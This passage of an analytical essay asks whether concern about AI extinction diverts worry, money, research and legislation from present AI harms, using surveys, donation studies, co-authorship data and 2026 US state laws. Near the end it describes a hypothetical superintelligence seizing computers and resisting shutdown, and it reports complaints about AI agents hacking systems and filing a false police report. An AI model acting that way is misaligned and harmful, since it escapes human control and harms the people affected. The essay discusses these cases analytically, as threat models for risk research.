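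The questionnaire itself also brought present harms to mind. Someone asked about biased software will probably say that it is bad, even if they might not otherwise have thought about it all week. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, and that qualifier is well chosen. The experiments are decent evidence against an automatic effect on worry, but weak evidence about what people think of unprompted.

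### What the pandemic did to concern about climate change

The psychologist Elke Weber originally developed the finite pool of worry hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and for a long time the evidence for it was thin. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) reports that the first experimental test had only 14 participants, all farmers. Those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate, and less about other risks such as political uncertainty, than those who saw only records of past seasons. Polls also seemed to support the hypothesis. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the world economy went into crisis. But American politicians were also changing their message on climate in those years, so the economic crisis may not have caused the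 drop.

Ekinci and Van Lange compare this hypothesis with a rival, affect generalisation, in which becoming frightened of one threat makes other threats seem worse too.

COVID-19 allowed a much better test because it was sudden and enormous and frightened people almost everywhere, while climate change continued. If worry comes from a fixed pool, worry about the climate should have dropped in the spring of 2020.

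Attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Shares of links about climate change fell by 80% as the virus spread, and recovered only briefly in autumn 2020, during record wildfires. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021 and found that people posted less about climate change as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022).

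British figures suggest that the pandemic displaced climate change more than it displaced other subjects. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a location attached in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064% during the next six months. About 1.5% of tweets in those six months contained "covid". If these had displaced all other subjects equally, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Many people wrote about the pandemic without using that word, but even if pandemic tweets were ten times as common, equal displacement would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

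So the pandemic must have reduced tweets about climate more than tweets about most other subjects. Perhaps it mainly occupied the people who tweet about public affairs, or perhaps there was less climate news to tweet about, since school strikes and marches are difficult to hold in a lockdown. In the second case, attention fell because climate campaigners had lost their usual means of making news, not because readers had no attention left for climate. A frightening story about AI doesn't prevent marches against police violence, so the drop in climate tweets may overstate how much AI could reduce attention to other causes.

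### Whether worry fell along with attention

In the UK, worry about climate change fell little, if at all, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, but when the question was about the UK alone, nearly equal shares chose each.

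These questions measured beliefs about seriousness more than feelings of worry. The Australian wildfires, among other events, also happened between the two surveys, and may have raised concern before the virus lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the virus was so much closer to their respondents' lives. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

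Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. A large American survey that followed the same people over time gave the same result. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who proposed the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper, which contains some of the best evidence against it.

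Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, used a panel of 7,998 Norwegians who had rated their worry about climate change in January 2020, before the virus reached the country, and again a year later. Average worry fell slightly, but fear of the virus doesn't seem to have been the cause. If it had been, the people who feared the virus most should have shown the largest drop, but among the 2,065 people who answered both sets of questions, worry about infection had no significant relationship with the change in climate worry. The fall was also confined to people born before 1980, although younger people were about as worried about the virus as most of their elders. In January 2021, people who worried more about infection tended to worry slightly more about the climate as well.

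Norway had few deaths, though, and its people were not very worried about catching the virus, so this worry may have been too weak to reduce their other worries much.

Smirnov and Hsieh, by contrast, saw support for the finite pool of worry in tweets about climate change, which became rarer and contained less fear and anger as the pandemic worsened. But tweets record only what people choose to say in public. British tweets about the climate fell by more than half while the beliefs of British survey respondents hardly changed, so a drop in tweets is weak evidence that people have stopped caring. The link between severe waves of COVID-19 and calmer climate tweets was also strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, according to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025).

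### Refugees, war and policy

Most of this research concerns climate change, which is only partly comparable to an injustice such as torture. Ekinci and Van Lange ran one experiment on climate change and another on refugees, and the second is a closer comparison. In the climate experiment, in May 2021, 402 people in the UK read a text about either COVID-19 or the history of doors. The refugee experiment tested the same kind of threat. Reading about COVID-19 made people more anxious in both experiments, but it did not change their intentions or behaviour when it came to helping refugees or the environment. People who felt closer to the pandemic seemed, if anything, more willing to help, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is only a lead for further research.

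Living through a real danger might affect people's other worries more than reading a text on a screen does. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Over half said that the war had changed their life completely. Of these people, 56% were worried about extreme weather from climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected relatively little. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the hardest-hit group had 2.35 times the odds of being highly rather than barely worried about it.

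This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry. But the survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war raised anyone's worry. Some people may be more anxious about everything. Others may tend to answer at the top of the scale, and the hardest-hit group included only people who had rated the war ten out of ten.

Support for policies may be easier to shift than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a large experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after a message about the climate alone. If the same happened with AI, talk of extinction could make people less willing to back a law against discrimination, even if they worried about discrimination as much as before.

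If COVID-19, which confined people to their homes and killed their relatives, barely reduced worry about climate change, a frightening interview about AI probably won't make many people stop caring about racism or poverty. But climate change had already had decades of publicity. A less familiar injustice, such as the treatment of the workers who filter violent text for chatbots, may never have become a lasting worry for anyone. People can hardly worry about something they have never heard of, so when an obscure injustice gets less attention, people may also worry about it less.

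### How the question can decide the answer

Researchers can ask people to rate each concern separately, or to rank their concerns or divide a fixed amount among them. These methods can produce very different results for the same person.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that only 3% of AI researchers said they were most worried about existential risk, which was not among the ten most common concerns, and calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype". Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a one-in-ten chance can still name misinformation as her greatest worry, and her answer won't show how strong her other worries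 are. Although the 3% figure is good evidence of what researchers worry about most, it does little to show that the other 97% are unconcerned about existential risk.

The same issue has caused a political quarrel over the moral circle, the boundary around everyone and everything a person thinks deserves moral concern. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reported seven studies suggesting that American liberals direct their compassion towards larger and looser groups than conservatives do. For instance, liberals expressed more concern for friends relative to family. In one study, people allocated moral concern across nested circles, from immediate family at the centre to all things in existence at the edge. Heatmaps of the answers later spread on social media. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that right-wing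 commentators and the Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

If worry about one danger reduced worry about another, people who came to care more about those in other countries or centuries would care less about those closer to home.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. Liane Young is an author of both this paper and the 2019 one. Kyle Fiore Law told Dolan that the older tasks assumed that concern expands outward step by step, and so were poorly suited to detecting whether concern for distant people reduces concern for close ones. His team mainly used the Moral Expansiveness Scale instead. According to *Moral expansiveness short form*, earlier psychologists had treated people and things as simply inside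 or outside the circle, while this scale allows for degrees of concern. Participants score each target from zero (outside the boundary) to three (in the inner circle), and they can give every target a three.

Law and colleagues found no trade-off when people could rate each group freely. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, people who gave high scores to human outgroups, such as followers of other religions, also tended to give high scores to their relatives. Among another 3,201 Americans, both liberals and conservatives rated family and friends well above outgroups, nature and AI systems. Liberals had larger moral circles because they cared more about marginalised people and the environment, but cared no less about the people close to them.

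Then Law and colleagues gave 899 people both tasks. The earlier result held on the free ratings, but trade-offs appeared when the same people divided 100 points of moral concern among the categories. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly fewer to family and friends, though family and friends still came first for everyone.

The trade-off in the points task follows from arithmetic. Everyone's points add up to 100, so a person who gives more to one category has to give less to the others. If the scores in all the categories vary equally, the average correlation between any two of them has to be

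average correlation = −1 ÷ (number of categories − 1)

When people divide 100 points among seven categories, the correlation between categories averages about −0.17 even if worry about one danger does not reduce worry about another. The fixed total is enough to produce this negative number, so it is not evidence about how people feel.

Letting people rate each concern separately can mislead in the opposite direction. Some people give high scores to almost everything, out of warmth or politeness or because nothing limits how many they can give, which makes all of a person's concerns appear to rise and fall together. That habit could explain some of the positive link between the two worries in Norway and between war and climate worry in Ukraine. An experiment that assigns people to groups at random, like Hoes and Gilardi's, mostly avoids this problem because each group should contain a similar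 number of generous raters. But its participants still rated each concern separately, so they could express concern about extinction without giving up concern for present harms.

Asking people to rate each concern separately is a better way to measure feelings, since a person can be upset about two things at once. Asking them to divide a fixed number of points among concerns is a better way to measure how they would divide their time or money, because an hour spent at a meeting about AI can't be spent at a meeting about prisons. But the points are hypothetical, and people may act quite differently when they have to give up real time or money, or when one good deed makes them feel excused from the next, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Real donations after disasters are better evidence than points about how people divide their money.

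Law and colleagues also studied a slightly different trade-off from the one in dispute here. They asked whether people neglect their families for strangers, while people who argue about AI and injustice are mostly comparing groups of strangers: those a catastrophe might kill, those software treats unfairly, and those a government is beating or starving. It is reassuring that wide concern doesn't seem to weaken people's strongest attachments, but concern for strangers is weaker to begin with and might give way more easily.

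### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners often want to know which warnings make people act, which is a different question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that wants the public to take part in governing AI, summarises the results in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. According to that summary, messages about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. CFG's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't relate a story about the end of humanity to their own lives.

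*From Catastrophic to Concrete* connects this to the difference between supporting something and putting it first. Most people favour strong regulation of AI when a pollster asks about it, but they rank AI low among public issues. This matters to legislators, who respond to the issues voters rank near the top.

None of this is evidence about whether one worry reduces another, because a message about jobs could move more people than a message about extinction without either one changing how much people worry about other things. A danger can also be real even if a message about it moves few people. The test took place before the warnings of autumn 2026, which may have made extinction feel less abstract.

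Ball says that predictions of doom attract more clicks than sober accounts do, and CFG says that existential risk is the worst theme for getting people to act. Both could be right, since people may click on a story without acting on it. In that case, extinction stories would take readers' time from other subjects without producing much action on extinction or anything else. To find out, researchers would have to follow readers for weeks and record what they read next and whether they joined a group, gave money or wrote to anyone.

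## Whether one cause takes money, researchers and laws from another

A foundation can't spend the same dollar on preventing extinction and on preventing malaria, even if its staff worry about both. Causes are most likely to compete where the total is fixed in advance, as with a foundation's grants for the year, a university's doctoral places or a committee's hearings. Even then, AI safety may not displace a closely related cause. A foundation that takes it up might cut its grants to opera companies and keep paying for mosquito nets.

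### How much money could move

Charitable work on AI receives so much less money than global health that it can have taken only a small share of global health's funding. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated in *Financing Global Health 2025* that governments and private donors would give poorer countries about $39 billion in health aid that year. In October 2025 ten American foundations formed a coalition, Humanity AI, and promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects jobs, education, democracy and culture, which is close to what AI ethics researchers study. Health aid is roughly 390 times what the coalition plans to spend in an average year. Earlier in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety.

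Health aid had also dropped by about $10 billion since 2024, mainly because the US government cut its contribution. If a year of Humanity AI's money and all $40 million of Open Philanthropy's had come out of health aid, they would account for only about 1% of that drop.

But a total this large can hide serious losses at particular charities, because many of them depend on one or two donors.

### What happens to other charities after a disaster

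Economists have used disasters to test whether a new need draws donations away from old ones. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx studied donations after deadly tornadoes in the United States. Nobody can predict where a tornado will kill people, so a sudden change in donations after one is probably a response to it. They used tax data for ZIP codes in the affected states more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, where people were unlikely to have lost their homes.

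Donations from these places rose by over $1 million for each person killed. Charities based in the same places showed no loss, and the estimate rules out more than 16% of the added donations having come at their expense. The method could miss losses at national charities with headquarters elsewhere.

In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm tracked individual British donors before and after major appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for a group of aid agencies. The appeals increased total giving. Donors changed when they gave to other charities, but did not give them less overall. A researcher who tracked donations for only a few weeks after an appeal could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had reduced giving to other charities.

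Both results are about large numbers of ordinary donors, who can pay for a new gift by eating out less. A foundation that has already set its budget can't do this. If it spends $10 million more on AI this year, it has to spend $10 million less on everything else, so the crowding-out rate across its other programmes is 100%.

The foundation could avoid this by increasing its budget. American law requires most private foundations to pay out at least about 5% of their assets each year, but one that expects a catastrophe within ten years has a reason to spend faster. The extra money would then come from grants it would otherwise have made in the 2040s. The disaster studies are weak evidence about foundations, partly because tornado appeals end within weeks, whereas AI safety organisations need money every year.

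### A funder that pays for both

Coefficient Giving is an obvious place to look for AI crowding out global health, because most of its money for both has come from the same couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2021 it tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. It then cut the 2022 figure to $350 million. In 2023 it planned to give about $100 million a year for three years.

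The 2021 plan is unusually useful because it gives some idea of what these charities would otherwise have received. A funder of AI safety did reduce its support for some very effective health charities, but the figures don't show that it moved the money to AI. The first cut followed a fall in share prices, which had shrunk the donors' fortune. The later figure was $400 million a year below the plan, ten times the sum in the 2025 call for AI safety research, though that call was only part of the funder's AI spending. Some of the difference may also have gone to other health programmes or remained unspent.

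Small AI ethics organisations did fairly well for funding in 2023, when talk of extinction first became common. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

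These grants make it hard to believe that fear of extinction immediately ruined AI ethics fundraising, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and Ford might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction, or less if that talk helped make AI seem urgent to its staff.

### Researchers who rarely work together

Roytburg and Miller studied how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers.

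Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers as mixed, because each author's papers, taken together, matched keywords from both lists. The field therefore seems less divided than it would from these authors' collaborations alone, 83.1% of which were between people in the same camp.

The percentages suggest that the calculation had no separate place for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stayed within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within ethics. If there are only two camps, then for each collaboration between them there must be 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share within one camp is then

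(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

which is exactly the published figure. So it seems that Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a camp. In both cases, the headline number makes the division look sharper than it is. On the other hand, one stray keyword is enough to make an author "mixed", so the 51% probably exaggerates how many people do serious work in both fields.

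Roytburg and Miller claim in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, but their results are about authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4%. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a few people having a great many co-authors, as in most sciences, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

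How many researchers are linked through chains of co-authors is better evidence of separation. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, moderately below the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random.

None of this shows that the fields compete. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but few people would conclude that skin research takes resources from cardiology. Conversely, researchers who compete for the same grant may often write papers together. Roytburg and Miller blame the division partly on separate funding streams, and if the streams are separate, a new grant for safety is less likely to take money from ethics.

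To test for competition, researchers would have to study what people do when the rewards change. They could compare university departments that narrowly won a large AI safety grant with departments that narrowly missed one, and see whether the winners hired fewer people in AI ethics. They could also ask doctoral students who chose safety what they would have done otherwise. If most said "algorithmic fairness", the fields would be competing for people, but if most said "computer graphics" or "a job at a bank", AI ethics would have lost very few people to safety.

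A charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, 80,000 Hours, announced in 2025 that it would focus its new work on helping people prepare for AI as capable as humans, while keeping its older material online. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also guided people towards other causes. Some readers who might have gone into global health will presumably now hear more about AI. Other causes now get less of the charity's limited staff time, although nobody has measured how many careers changed as a result.

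### Laws and public attention in 2023

The 2023 data that Swoboda and colleagues used against the distraction argument contained five kinds of evidence: the grants to AI ethics organisations, new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and a comparison with environmentalism. The analyst who assembled the evidence worked in AI governance, had more ties to AI safety than to AI ethics, and thought no single piece was conclusive.

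The policy evidence was mostly reassuring. It included President Biden's executive order and bills introduced in Congress on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The bills show that politicians were still interested in present harms, but they don't show that victims got new protections, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 looks more like crowding out, because a summit has a limited number of sessions. Three of its four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national laws and existing international processes were better places to deal with present harms. Whether the summit took attention away from those harms depends on whether governments did deal with them elsewhere.

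The search data covered 14 topics, people and organisations linked to AI ethics or present harms. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by an estimated 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1 and those for copyright by 0.3, but the copyright result is hard to interpret because the term covers far more than AI. The other ten estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

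The analysis allowed for general interest in AI, but it assumed that no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For example, an interview in which Bender ridicules talk of extinction would lead people to make both kinds of search.

AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge of interest in extinction risk from AI as before it. The comparison with environmentalism was less clear. Climate change dominates environmental politics even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. This might suggest that climate change distracts from air pollution, but rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they took up climate change.

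ChatGPT had increased interest in almost every AI topic by 2023, so AI's present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without concern about extinction. The data do count against the idea that this concern had made people overlook present harms. They provide very little evidence about poverty or police violence, which might have lost attention to AI as a whole.

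### What the coalitions of autumn 2026 asked for

By September 2026 some AI safety groups were lobbying the US Senate together with organisations that mostly work on other issues. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter of 16 September to the Senate's leaders from 20 organisations and five individuals. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports, the democracy group Common Cause, and Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology.

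They wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and to require independent evaluations of the models. They also wanted states to remain free to add stricter rules than those in any federal law. They called these demands the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework. They then listed protection for whistleblowers and extra safety requirements for children's use of chatbots among "other important measures". The letter contains nothing about discrimination, surveillance or jobs.

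Common Sense Media, a children's organisation, can sign a letter about catastrophic risk and still press for child safety in other letters and bills. Its signature therefore doesn't prove that catastrophe had become a higher priority than child safety. It may have lost nothing by signing, and it may have gained allies who will support it in return.

No dedicated civil rights group signed. Two days earlier, Common Cause (2026) and eight other organisations, including the Legal Defense Fund and the National Fair Housing Alliance, had sent the Senate's leaders a separate letter about a section of a digital assets bill. The section would let financial firms test AI under exemptions from existing law, and the groups feared this would weaken protection against discrimination in lending and housing. They cited research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with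 less economic opportunity.

Common Cause was the only organisation to sign both letters. One letter was about a future framework for AI and the other about an exemption in a financial bill, so the two groups' requests didn't obviously conflict. They would compete if the Senate's leaders had time to deal with only one.

Civil rights advocates have named other competitors for attention. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays on hiring, disability, housing, surveillance and voting. In it, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, complained that discussion of AI was almost entirely about profits and "the race for global AI dominance". If she is right, interest in profits and rivalry with China have drawn more attention away from workers rejected by biased programs than fear of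 extinction has.

The clearest claim of diverted effort comes from a lawsuit. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the plaintiffs saying they have had to take resources from other planned work to deal with the threats these models pose. If they are right, some of that work may have been unrelated to AI, since Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), appeared on a website that also carries campaigns on drug prices, trade and climate change.

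But the plaintiffs have a legal reason to make this claim. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the conduct it objects to. The claim may still be true, but this incentive makes it weaker evidence than the same complaint in an internal budget. The plaintiffs also blame the diversion on the companies' products, not on other campaigners' talk of extinction.

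Their case rests on recent incidents as well as future dangers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing AI agents that broke into computer systems, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are present harms, but they also support a warning about loss of control. A court order against new models would do little for someone an existing hiring program has unfairly rejected.

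### Civil rights and the dispute over state laws

In the United States, the fight over AI law has largely been about whether the federal government can override the states. This matters a lot to people who want protection from discrimination, because states have written most of the rules. In August 2026, civil rights advocates warned that federal policy could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI, as Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*.

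The table shows what had happened to four state laws by late 2026.

| Law | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing | Legislature replaced much of it with a weaker law in May 2026 |
| Illinois AI in Employment Law | Discrimination at work | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Risks from large developers' systems | Governor signed it in July 2026 |
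| New York RAISE Act | Safety of the most advanced models | Enacted, with effect from January 2027 |

Colorado was the biggest loss for civil rights groups. The original law, the first of its kind in the country, would have made companies and governments disclose how their AI systems help make important decisions about people. Under the replacement, they only have to tell people that they are using AI, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer, in *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, welcomed the change as a reprieve for employers because it removed most duties to assess a system's effects, manage its risks and report algorithmic discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, regretted the same change in *Colorado Legislature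 Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Two months after Colorado's retreat, Illinois required large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law*, 2026). From these two states alone, a reader could conclude that laws on catastrophe were replacing laws on discrimination.

A simpler explanation for what happened in Colorado is pressure from people who thought the law was too strict or objected to its aims. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law with reservations and spent two years urging legislators to revise it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the law, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled. The rewrite dropped the bias audits and a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul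 of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). There is no sign that legislators gave up the audits to make time for work on extinction risk.

Illinois now has both kinds of law. AI Law Tracker, a website for businesses, lists the state's employment law as an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect six months before the governor signed the safety law. Passing one law didn't prevent the state from passing the other, though Illinois might have gone further on discrimination without the safety bill.

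Federal officials have singled out discrimination law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. In Denver, Westword titled its report *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute.

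The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would affect the two kinds of law differently. The bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are typical subjects of laws on catastrophic risk, such as the one in Illinois. States would remain free to apply their general laws, protect children, and regulate the organisations and people that use AI. For example, a state could still punish a landlord for using a biased program to choose tenants, although a court that read "developer" broadly might narrow this freedom.

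In November Trahan proposed amending the bill to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The change would mainly help state safety laws, because the bill already exempted many civil rights protections. So the original bill threatened safety laws, whereas the executive branch has most directly threatened laws against discrimination. Civil rights groups suffered setbacks in 2026, but mostly because of the administration, a reluctant governor and businesses that didn't want the duties.

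### A shared opponent and shared priorities

Civil rights groups and AI safety groups both want to keep states free to regulate AI, which gives them a common opponent in Washington. They may still ask a senator for different things. Politicians can take up only so many demands, and safety groups are becoming more forceful. In October 2026, Guardrails Action told candidates to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). A candidate who makes that promise may feel that she has dealt with AI and can ignore biased hiring software, or she may hire an AI adviser who ends up working on both problems.

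Their priorities would become clear if Congress offered to help one side at the other's expense. Suppose a bill set binding safety tests for the most advanced models but overrode every state law against algorithmic discrimination. Read literally, the September letter commits its signatories to oppose that bill, because they asked Congress to let states add their own rules. But they put binding federal standards first, and nobody yet knows whether the AI safety groups that signed would turn those standards down to save a law like Colorado's.

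## How present harms and catastrophic risk affect each other

Some researchers think that the harms AI does now make a later catastrophe more likely, so work on one problem often helps with the other. If they are right, it would be easier to choose between, for example, a law on biased hiring and safety tests for advanced models, and people who argue about which concern should come first partly share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. The claim is much more plausible for some harms than for others.

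### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

In most stories about AI ending humanity, a single event causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. In the standard example, people tell a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, to make as many paperclips as it can. It takes over computers so that it can plan better, then uses the better plans to take over factories and power stations. It also resists being switched off, because then it couldn't make paperclips.

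Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that AI causes "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that wear down a society's resilience until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

An electricity grid shows how this could work. Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts and its power stations can supply 115. If a storm knocks out 10, the region still has enough. Now suppose that three minor faults have each taken out 4 and nobody has hurried to repair them. Supply is down to 103, so the same storm leads to a blackout, and the unrepaired faults are much of the cause.

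Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made people doubt whatever they see, household devices have become easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official messages riot, and governments busy with domestic problems can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

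This story shows that the harms could worsen one another, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need simulations and ways to measure how close a society is to the threshold. The story's trigger, blackouts on three continents, would also be a catastrophe for a healthy society, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the earlier erosion.

Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than past ones did, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The same connections let scientists share the virus's genome within weeks and develop vaccines within a year. So the accumulative hypothesis is more convincing about catastrophic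 risk than about existential risk.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the two kinds of risk need different remedies, and a country could carry out one well and the other badly. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, much as nuclear weapons are controlled. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

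### How a present harm could raise the risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that such AI could be an existential risk factor. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

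One of their paths involves rivalry between states. A government fears that a rival will get ahead in AI, so it spends more on its own systems and tests them less. This makes an uncontrollable system more likely. The rivalry also makes nuclear war more likely, and it uses up money and attention that could have gone into preventing other disasters.

Another path starts when police use face recognition to identify a government's opponents. The opponents then find it harder to organise, and eventually nobody can remove the government. If such governments spread across the world and lasted indefinitely, they would count as an existential catastrophe even if they didn't kill everyone, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects.

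Lost jobs could lead to a similar result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how governments and companies that rely on AI instead of workers might have less reason to serve ordinary people. Strikes would lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens. People might then lack the power to reverse the change. As the paper notes, Bostrom raised the general idea in 2002, writing that humanity's potential, or even its core values, might slowly erode.

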